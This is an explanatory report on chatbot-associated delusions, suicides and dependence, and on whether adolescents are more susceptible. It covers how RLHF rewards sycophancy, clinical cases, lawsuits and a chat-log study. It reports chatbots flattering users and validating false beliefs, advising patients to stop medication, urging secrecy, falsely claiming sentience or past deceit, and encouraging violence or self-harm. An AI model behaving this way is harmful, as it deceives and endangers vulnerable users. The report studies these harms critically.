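# Psychological harms of conversational AI, and whether children and adolescents are more susceptible

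## Conversational AI, delusions and related harms

A conversational AI, or chatbot, is a program that uses a large language model to converse in ordinary language. Some companies market chatbots as general assistants, and OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known of these. Others market companions, such as Replika, which act as a friend or partner. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of the psychiatric literature, puts the number of people who use ChatGPT each week at over 800 million. Many of them talk to it about private troubles as well as using it for homework and letters.

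Since 2025, relatives, journalists and clinicians have described users who developed false beliefs during long exchanges with a chatbot, became suicidal, or came to depend on the program. Some of these users died. Augustin and colleagues point out that no reported case has yet established that a chatbot caused the delusions. Whether children and adolescents run a greater risk than adults from the same use is a separate question.

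### How training rewards agreement

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but has no consistent way of answering people, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, they usually start by tuning the base model on examples of good replies. They then have it write replies to many prompts, score each reply, and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores can reflect correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer.

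Those scores are based on human ratings. People can't rate every reply, so developers show them pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the chatbot's replies. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It tends to make the chatbot produce whatever raters consistently like, whether or not anyone intended it.

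Human raters tend to prefer chatbot replies that agree with the user, though only modestly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset of human ratings, labelled them for 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy, and checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of the truth.

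In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training amplifies small preferences. In their idealised account, training multiplies the base model's probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Training makes agreement with a false claim more common exactly when e^(βr) is higher, on average, for replies that agree with the claim than for replies that correct it.

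If a base model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its replies, and each endorsement scores one point more than a correction, the share of endorsements rises to about 40% with β at 1 and about 65% with β at 2. The shift also scales with p(1 − p), where p is the starting share, so the share barely changes if the base model almost never endorses the claim. That may be part of why a chatbot can keep correcting a user about the date of a battle but come to agree that the user's new theory is profound.

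In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Among several changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because the users who tried it before launch liked it.

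The newest evidence suggests that people do not simply reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded each user's claim for validity before asking which reply people preferred, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In the dataset family that Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on replies, and only 1.5 points in a dataset from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

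Chatbot Arena voters were an exception on moral and personal matters. Even when the user's claim was invalid, they leaned towards the more validating reply, by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators leaned very slightly the other way. The result therefore depends a good deal on who does the rating and on the topic. Developers also use language models as judges, but replacing human raters does not solve the problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, a small model trained on them agreed inappropriately about three points more often than one trained on instructions that played those values down.

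### Long conversations, memory and companion personas

Training sets a chatbot's general tendency, and the conversation then shifts it. A chatbot generates each reply from the text of the exchange so far, so a user's claims influence the next answer. Augustin and colleagues stress that nothing brings the exchange to an end. A friend gets tired or irritated and changes the subject, whereas a chatbot will go on elaborating the same idea at any hour. Users can also unintentionally coax it out of the role of assistant and into another role.

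In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models debated users who kept objecting and became significantly more likely to switch to the user's side over ten turns. Objections full of personal language and experience worked best. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists safeguards in long conversations among the things the company still had to strengthen.

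Many chatbots also store facts about the user and use them in later conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then generated personal advice from five models with and without material from those conversations. A short memory profile of the student raised excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about seven percentage points across 14 models. Long neutral analytical text lowered it slightly, which suggests that personal content matters more than length.

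Companion products use the same memory differently. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) gives the example of a Replika-style message that recalls a stressful meeting the user described the week before and adds that the user has always been resilient. People probably give praise tied to a shared past more weight than an assistant's remark about a spreadsheet, but the example is an illustration and not a measurement of that effect.

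### The harms and how they differ

Press coverage often runs several conditions together. They differ in what has gone wrong and in what would help. The examples below are invented.

| Harm | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion | A fixed false belief that does not yield to contrary evidence | A man is certain that car alarms in his street carry messages for him, and a mechanic's explanation makes no difference |
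| Psychosis | A loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thought | A student hears voices that nobody else hears, believes her lecturers planted them, and talks in sentences that nobody can follow |
| Mania | A period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, often with little need for sleep | A woman sleeps three hours a night for ten days, talks without pause and orders stock for four new businesses |
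| Suicidal crisis | A state in which a person seriously considers ending their life and may act soon | A man who has lost his job tells a chatbot that he does not expect to be alive next week |
| Emotional dependence | Reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that crowds out other people and is hard to give up | A woman cancels on her friends to talk to a companion chatbot, and has twice tried to stop |

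Hallucinations here are perceptions without an outside stimulus, such as hearing voices when no one is speaking. Engineers also use the word for false statements in a chatbot's output, and *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2026 review, warns against confusing the two meanings.

These conditions can overlap. Severe mania often brings delusions, and a person with delusions may become suicidal. But people can also become suicidal or dependent on a chatbot without holding a false belief. Someone who cancels on her friends to talk to a chatbot may know that it is a program. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly puts psychosis and mania in one category, self-harm and suicide in another, and emotional reliance in a third.

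There is least agreement about what counts as dependence. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, is developing a screening questionnaire, which he described in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*. It distinguishes functional dependence, where someone can no longer complete tasks without a chatbot, from relational dependence, where someone prefers the chatbot to family and friends or feels that it understands them better than anyone. Sarma regards neither as a problem on its own. He also mentions a colleague's patient with health anxiety who asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day and gets the same sensible, reassuring answer each time. The repetition may make her anxiety worse even though no single reply is sycophantic or wrong, and there is no person in the conversation to notice it.

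It can be hard to tell a delusion from a mistaken belief. For example, a retired engineer might spend his evenings with a chatbot working on a theory that prime numbers explain gravity. He talks of little else and has written to two professors. The theory is wrong, but people often hold wrong theories with enthusiasm, and psychiatrists use a milder term, the overvalued idea, for a preoccupation that dominates someone's life but that the person can still doubt to some degree. The difference lies in how he responds to disproof. If he rechecks his work when a professor points out an error, he is still open to correction. The belief has become fixed if he decides instead that the professor belongs to a group trying to bury the theory, and each further objection makes him more certain. By then, the belief has often shifted from gravity to his own special role in revealing the theory.

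Chatbots make this test harder to apply. The definition of a delusion presupposes that the person has met contrary evidence, but a man may not have met any if his only reader is a chatbot that has praised every draft for three months. He might be ill, or he might be trusting a bad source, in which case one frank conversation could change his mind. It can be hard to tell which until someone challenges the belief. Most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment, as Augustin and colleagues acknowledge, so some may involve beliefs that would not meet the criteria for a diagnosis.

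### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

The press took up the phrase "AI psychosis" in 2025, but many clinicians dislike it, partly because of the word "psychosis". Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues examined 17 cases from media reports. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, they found clear signs of delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought typical of a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that available accounts mention hallucinations and thought disorder far less than delusions. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term "AI-associated delusions".

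This objection is weaker than it looks. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) summarises the American diagnostic manual as defining psychosis by one or more core symptoms, so delusions alone can be enough. Newspaper stories are also poor evidence of whether a patient has disorganised thought, since the reporter has usually seen chat logs and spoken to relatives but has not examined the patient.

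Sarma objects to the term "AI psychosis" because it implies that AI is the cause. One of his patients, who has bipolar disorder, takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania rather than its cause, and heavy chatbot use could be a similar sign. A chatbot could also worsen an episode, or bring it on sooner, in someone who would have fallen ill anyway. Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot could trigger psychosis in a person with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure.

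Others doubt that there is a new phenomenon to name. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) points out that patients in earlier decades believed they were receiving special messages through the radio, the television and later the internet. Augustin and colleagues accept this history but note that a radio could not reply to the patient. They propose, as a working hypothesis, that delusions about a technology are giving way to delusions that people build in conversation with it. There is still little research on AI psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on it, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. Hudon and Stip use the term only as a description, as do Olisaeloka and colleagues.

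In this report, "AI-associated psychosis" means psychosis that appears or worsens alongside chatbot use. It is not a formal diagnosis, and it leaves open whether chatbot use triggered the illness, worsened it or merely coincided with it. Augustin and colleagues reserve a narrower term, "AI-associated delusions", for false beliefs that user and chatbot have actively built together. That definition assumes the chatbot contributed, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out. The broader term also covers mania with psychotic symptoms and the relapse of an existing illness.

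### From a 2023 warning to the reports of 2025

In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He did so before he had any cases to report. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him describing the idea as a "gut feeling" he had after trying the programs himself.

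*ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) recounts Østergaard's argument that cognitive dissonance might feed delusions in people already prone to them. Chatbot users feel as if they are corresponding with a real person while knowing that they are not. The programs' inner workings are also obscure enough to leave room for suspicion. Østergaard illustrated the danger with imaginary patients, one of whom stayed up all night with a chatbot, came up with a plan to save the planet and emailed it to Al Gore.

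For nearly two years this remained speculation, although users and especially their relatives began writing to him. In 2025, newspapers and magazines reported a series of cases in which people had developed severe delusions after prolonged chatbot use. A few of these cases ended in death. That summer he returned to the subject in an editorial subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases", in which he now emphasised chatbots' tendency to agree with users. He argued that because companies optimise chatbots on user feedback, the programs confirm and praise people who need guiding back to reality.

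Østergaard said he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but added that his opinion was of little interest until somebody tested it. He asked for case reports by clinicians who had examined the patient, interviews with people who had been through such episodes, and experiments with volunteers. Clinical reports soon appeared. Pierre, Sarma and colleagues published one of the first, *You're Not Crazy*, in late 2025, with the term "AI-associated psychosis" in its title.

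## Reported cases and what is known about them

Clinicians who have examined the patient give the best evidence on an individual case. They can take a history, run a drug test and ask relatives when the symptoms began. Press accounts lack such an examination, and in the complaint that opens a lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers choose what to quote.

### Clinical reports

*You're Not Crazy*, by Pierre, Sarma and colleagues, describes a patient, Ms. A, who was a 26-year-old medical professional. She took an antidepressant and methylphenidate, a stimulant, for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She had never had psychosis or mania. She had worked with language models before, though not with chatbots, and understood well how they worked.

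The woman began using GPT-4o after about 36 hours without proper sleep while on call. Along with mundane questions, she asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was supposed to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT replied that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online, and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it replied, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

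A few hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, talking fast and jumping between ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. The delusions cleared completely on one of these, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days. Doctors diagnosed "unspecified psychosis" but had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder.

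Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred, used it as a therapist and talked to it about a man she liked. By then the service had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, after losing sleep on flights, she again believed that she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, responded to cariprazine again and left after three days.

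The chat log makes this case unusually informative, because Pierre and colleagues could see the chatbot encouraging the belief while it was still forming. They concluded that the chatbot had helped to form the delusion, but they could not separate its effect from that of the sleeplessness, the stimulant, the existing mood disorder and what Ms. A called a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking". The second episode makes the chatbot's role harder to determine, because those delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Pierre has seen a handful of such cases, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

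Drugs played a larger part in a case from Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire, which Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe in *Machine Madness*. A 41-year-old man called the police because he felt "spooked" and believed that "unseen forces" were targeting him over his work with AI. He had been writing about what he called quantum research and using AI to generate symbols, one of which reminded him of one from his childhood. He had a history of drug-induced psychosis, and laboratory tests supported his father's account that he was using cannabis and testosterone. His father also said that his son was sleeping very little because he worked ever longer hours with AI. The man declined admission and left the next day.

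Caldwell and Ho think the AI work probably made him worse by keeping him from sleeping. That is plausible, but they quote no chat log and could not follow him up. Whether the program endorsed any of his ideas is unknown, and the drugs could explain much of the episode.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), a literature review, summarises the case of a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis. He spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah and described as "the only person that understands me". The chatbot endorsed his fear that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him not to take his antipsychotic pills, so his illness looked resistant to treatment. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness and helped him rebuild contact with other people.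 The chatbot's contribution is easier to identify here than in most cases, because untreated psychosis tends to persist whatever started it.

The case of a Danish man in his twenties comes closest to lacking the usual risk factors. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, used no drugs and generally slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. He was under strain, with a master's thesis to finish, a foot injury and serious illness in the family. In early 2025 he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt that the program knew him, and he began to use it much more. Over the following weeks he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market well enough to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT endorsed these ideas and urged him to keep them from people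 who did not understand him.

His relatives took him to hospital after he contacted several prominent politicians. Doctors eventually diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. He recovered without taking the antipsychotic they prescribed, and seven months after discharge he was working full-time and had no symptoms. He is sure he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and the psychiatrist who treated him agrees. However, a first manic episode often comes in the late teens or twenties, sometimes after a period of stress. Nobody can observe what would have happened to him without a chatbot.

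### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

Two of the best-known cases in the press are based on long chat logs that the users gave to *The New York Times*. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions. In May 2025, after a painful break-up, he asked it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. Within about a week, he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape by detaching his mind from it.

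In the log, ChatGPT told Torres that he was one of a small number of souls placed in false systems to wake others. It advised him to stop his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and spend less time with other people. It also told him that he would survive an act that would have killed him, if he believed in it fully enough. When he grew suspicious and challenged it, ChatGPT wrote that it had lied to him and to a dozen others, then suggested that he alert OpenAI and the press. There is no reason to think that this account was any more accurate than its earlier claims, since a chatbot has no access to a record of people it has deceived.

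The log is good evidence of what the program wrote. Most of what the public knows about Torres himself comes from him and his mother, who said that he had no history of mental illness that would explain a break with reality. He was taking ketamine, which can itself cause feelings of unreality, and no published clinical report examines how much it contributed. When the newspaper reported his story in June 2025, he was still talking to ChatGPT and had come to believe that it was sentient. OpenAI responded in general terms, saying that ChatGPT can feel more personal than earlier technologies, especially to vulnerable people, and that it was working to reduce the ways the program might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour.

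In the same month, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto in his late forties, asked ChatGPT about the number pi after his son showed him a video. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, he and ChatGPT developed what he took to be a new kind of mathematics. He came to think it could break the encryption that protects the internet, and wrote to security agencies and experts to warn them. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the ideas were real, and it kept reassuring him. He finally asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about the theory, and Gemini rated the chance that it was true as close to zero. When Brooks went back to ChatGPT, it conceded that the discovery was not real.

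It is doubtful that Brooks had a delusion in the strict sense, because he kept looking for contrary evidence and gave the belief up soon after he found some. A psychiatrist who read parts of the log for the newspaper saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but had not examined him. Brooks may have been closer to someone who trusted a bad source for three weeks and suffered greatly for it.

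Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that the product's design had caused his crisis. The company called the suits filed that month heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people to help. Brooks also works for the Human Line Project, a support group that hired him as its first employee, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. He therefore has a stake in how people understand his case, although the log does not depend on his memory.

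### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had talked to chatbots playing fictional characters on Character.AI, especially one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

Published messages leave little doubt that Setzer was deeply attached to the character and told it about suicidal thoughts. In one exchange, it told him not to talk like that. In the last, which does not mention suicide, he wrote that he would come home to her, and the character asked him to come as soon as possible. Garcia alleges that the company built the product to draw children into dependence, that its characters engaged her son in sexual conversation, and that this caused his death. Her lawyers present the last exchange as encouragement to suicide,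 but a program built for role-play could have produced the same words simply by continuing a love scene. Under either reading, the product could have been dangerous for a boy in his state.

Setzer was diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child. His parents noticed him withdrawing and sent him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. Character.AI expressed its condolences and contested the claims. It said Setzer had himself rewritten some of the character's replies to make them explicit, and argued in court that the constitutional protection of free speech covers a chatbot's output.

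Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his parents found his later conversations with it on his phone after he died. In August, they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. Their lawyers also say they will prove that the company rushed the product to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The parents further allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to apply the same technology to conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

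OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its reply to the court, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between, and a boy with earlier suicidal thoughts may be among those such replies would harm most. To weigh the two accounts, a reader would need the whole exchange in order, including what Raine wrote just before and after each reply. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders have only the passages each side has selected.

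### Where the lawsuits stand

Garcia's suit will probably never produce a finding on what caused her son's death, because she and several other families agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character.AI and Google. The parties did not publish the terms, and the settlement is not evidence for or against the allegations.

The Raine and Brooks suits are among 12 suits against OpenAI that Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated on 3 February under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the questions that the suits share, such as what internal documents the company must hand over. It is not a judgment about who is right. OpenAI supported the step and Raine's father opposed it. Murphy also paused most activity in the cases until a trial judge took over. Torres is not a plaintiff in any of the 12 suits.

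The California proceeding has kept growing. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, filed four more suits with other lawyers on 14 October 2026 and expects them to be added to it. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). On the same day, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and their examples of harm include the encouragement of suicide and of delusions. By early December, there was no public sign of a trial date in the California proceeding or of a ruling on whether ChatGPT had caused any of the injuries.

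### How cases come to light

Etienne Brisson, a Canadian in his mid-twenties, founded the Human Line Project in March 2025 to support people harmed by conversations with chatbots. According to The Logic, a Canadian business publication, its staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for stories and send questionnaires to the people concerned or their friends and relatives. They ask whether the person lost a job, went to hospital or believes the AI is conscious.

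The Logic reported in 2026 that the project had helped 357 people, the latest published count. An earlier article put the number of documented cases at more than 240. Stephen (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report from March that the project had collected stories from 22 countries, including 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations. The Hustle reports that the support group has about 400 members, around 20 of whom attend each week's meetings. These totals measure different things, so a larger number does not necessarily mean that cases are increasing. None of the published counts is broken down by age.

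Publicity also brings further cases to light. The Pulitzer Center reports that a man named Jim had a breakdown while using Grok, xAI's chatbot. He had once been addicted to heroin and was later diagnosed with ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder, but he had never had psychosis or mania. Months after recovering, he came across an article about Brisson's group in the news feed on his new phone. The Danish patient's story surfaced in a similar way. He had mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the hospital, but the staff did not pursue it. About six months after leaving, he read a newspaper article whose writer had looked for Danish cases and found none, and he contacted the writer. His psychiatrist read the chat log only after that.

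That sequence suggests that hospitals miss cases, and that people who have read about AI-associated psychosis may reinterpret an earlier illness as a case of it, rightly or wrongly. Someone who became manic while talking to a chatbot every night is also far more likely to contact a reporter than someone who became manic while playing chess online.

The collections also overlap. Brooks appears in newspaper coverage, is a plaintiff and works for the Human Line Project. According to Brisson, the project referred 12 of the 19 people whose chat logs Stanford researchers studied. Abesadze and colleagues list 35 entries in their review and in places call them clinical cases, but the entries include opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 Chinese students and a separate review of 36 cases from the media. One entry covers three autistic patients aged 14, 17 and 30. The youngest formed an intense attachment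 to a chatbot and died by suicide, which closely matches Setzer's case. Adding up the published totals would probably count some people two or three times.

### Why the cases give neither a rate nor an age pattern

Cases collected by the press can't show how often chatbot users come to harm, because they give neither the total number of new cases over a stated period nor the number of people who used chatbots during it. *The New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises within about a year, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature. This establishes that such crises happen, but the count includes only those that reporters found and could confirm. The true number could be slightly higher or many times higher, and some of the people counted might have fallen ill without using a chatbot.

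Comparing ages is even harder, because the chance that a case becomes public probably depends on the person's age. A child's death draws more coverage than a middle-aged man's two weeks in hospital. Parents may also search a dead child's phone, and they can sue on the child's behalf. If 10 million adults and 1 million adolescents used a chatbot in the same way, and one in 100,000 in each group had a serious crisis, there would be 100 adult cases and 10 adolescent ones. If reporters covered half the adolescent cases but only one in 20 adult cases, they would publish five of each. Dividing the published cases by the number of users would then make the risk look ten times as high for adolescents, although it was the same for both groups. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real reporting rates.

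Press coverage may also be biased in the opposite direction, underreporting delusions in adolescents even as it gives a great deal of attention to their suicides. An adult can share a chat log and agree to be named, but a family may want to keep a 15-year-old's psychotic episode private, and a careful editor may decline to identify the child.

Published cases differ by age as this would predict. The best-known adolescent cases, Setzer and Raine, concern suicide, and neither rests mainly on a claim that the boy held a delusion. Most reported cases of delusion concern adults, including Torres, Brooks and a 54-year-old Los Angeles writer who went to the beach to meet a soulmate who never came (CBS News, *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*). The media review that Abesadze and colleagues include found that severe outcomes were disproportionately reported among adolescents. This could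 be because adolescents come to worse harm, or because their cases have to be more severe than adults' before anyone publishes them.

Reported suicides after chatbot use include adults as well as minors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an article on a law blog, gives the ages of the dead in the five wrongful-death suits covered by the original request for coordination: 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Treating suicide after chatbot use as only a childhood problem would leave out most of these cases. However, the lawyers chose which suits to bring, so the ages are weak evidence of who is most at risk.

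## What chat logs and model tests show

Researchers can use whole chat logs to count how often a chatbot did something, which they can't do with the excerpts quoted in lawsuits. They can also send the same messages to newer models to see whether the replies have improved.

### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The team found them through its own survey, run between September 2025 and January 2026, through the Human Line Project, and through referrals from journalists. The team left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the study can't show how common delusions are among people who report harm.

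The 4,761 conversations had a median length of 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. One user accounts for 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total. Of the messages with a recorded model, 81% were exchanged with GPT-4o.

About half of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user who was writing a screenplay had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with it. Another started by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. A third showed the chatbot articles that contradicted its claims about AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them. One of the users died by suicide.

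Moore and colleagues use the term "delusional spiral" for a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up each other's false claims. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), the user offers a grandiose or paranoid idea, and the chatbot affirms it and sometimes adds to it.

The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, which are labels for things that happen in a message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot implying that it has feelings. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label the 391,562 messages. The model read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A code was applied if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

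The researchers then checked 560 of these decisions. Three of them judged each message without seeing the model's label, and the model matched the majority 77.9% of the time. The model's agreement with the majority was 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers' agreement with each other was 0.61 on a similar measure, so the codes are partly a matter of judgement.

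In the check, the model applied a label 299 times, and the human majority agreed with only 183 of those. It missed just eight messages that the humans would have labelled, so the published rates are more likely to be too high than too low. Agreement also varied by code. The majority upheld 13 of 14 labels for a chatbot claiming sentience, 8 of 12 for a user expressing a delusion, and only 4 of 13 for a chatbot attaching grand significance to the user or their ideas. These samples are small, with 20 messages for each code.

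Averaged across the 19 people, 15.5% of a user's messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages claimed or implied that it was sentient. Both averages weight each person equally, so the person with 125 messages counts as much as the person with 121,415. The sentience figure is more trustworthy because its labels were more reliable.

The headline figure for sycophancy is less informative. The first version of the paper gives it as over 80% of chatbot messages in one place and over 70% in another, and Moore and colleagues use 70% in their summary. But the category includes any reply that encourages the user or sums up what they just said, as a good listener would. In a later test, the code for affirmation picked out a reply that congratulated someone on 30 days sober. Sycophancy in the sense of agreeing regardless of the truth must be rarer than 70%, though the study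 doesn't show by how much.

### Romance, sentience and longer conversations

Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. The first version of the paper also gives a count of 19 out of 19, probably because that count includes users with only one labelled message, while the count of 15 requires at least five. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

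Moore and colleagues counted how many messages followed each one in a conversation, and compared messages at the same relative position. After a romantic message from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer.

The analysis adjusts for a message's position in the conversation but not for who the user is, so it can't show whether romantic replies keep people talking. Someone who enjoys hours of romantic role-play will contribute both romantic messages and long conversations, even if the replies didn't make them stay longer. The authors accept that romance could be a result of heavy use as well as a cause. A better test would compare conversations by the same person, and the best would vary the chatbot's replies at random.

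### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two of the researchers read every message that the model labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones. The table shows how often the chatbot responded in each way within the next three messages. One reply can do more than one of these things, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
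|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act or, for suicide, pointed to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or assisted the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The first version of the paper also says once that the chatbot encouraged violence in 17% of cases. That looks like a mistake, since 16.7% is the share in which it discouraged violence, and Moore and colleagues give 33.3% for encouragement in their summary.

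These percentages, including the 33.3%, mostly describe a handful of people, because only two users sent five or more violent messages and only three sent five or more suicidal ones. Futurism reported that Moore called such conversations "edge cases" within the group. The researchers also confirmed the users' messages by hand, but not all of the chatbot's replies. In the check of 560 messages, a majority of the human reviewers upheld only 3 of 10 labels for encouraging violence and 3 of 10 for encouraging self-harm, so the true shares could be much lower.

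Some replies, though rare, were clearly dangerous. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her at his side.

### What the logs lack

The study has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. A novelist who spends three hours a day with GPT-4o writing about a machine that wakes up might have a log with as much praise and as many claims to sentience as any of the 19, and still be well. If many such logs exist, these replies alone can't explain why other people were harmed. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe what happened to their participants and can't separate delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

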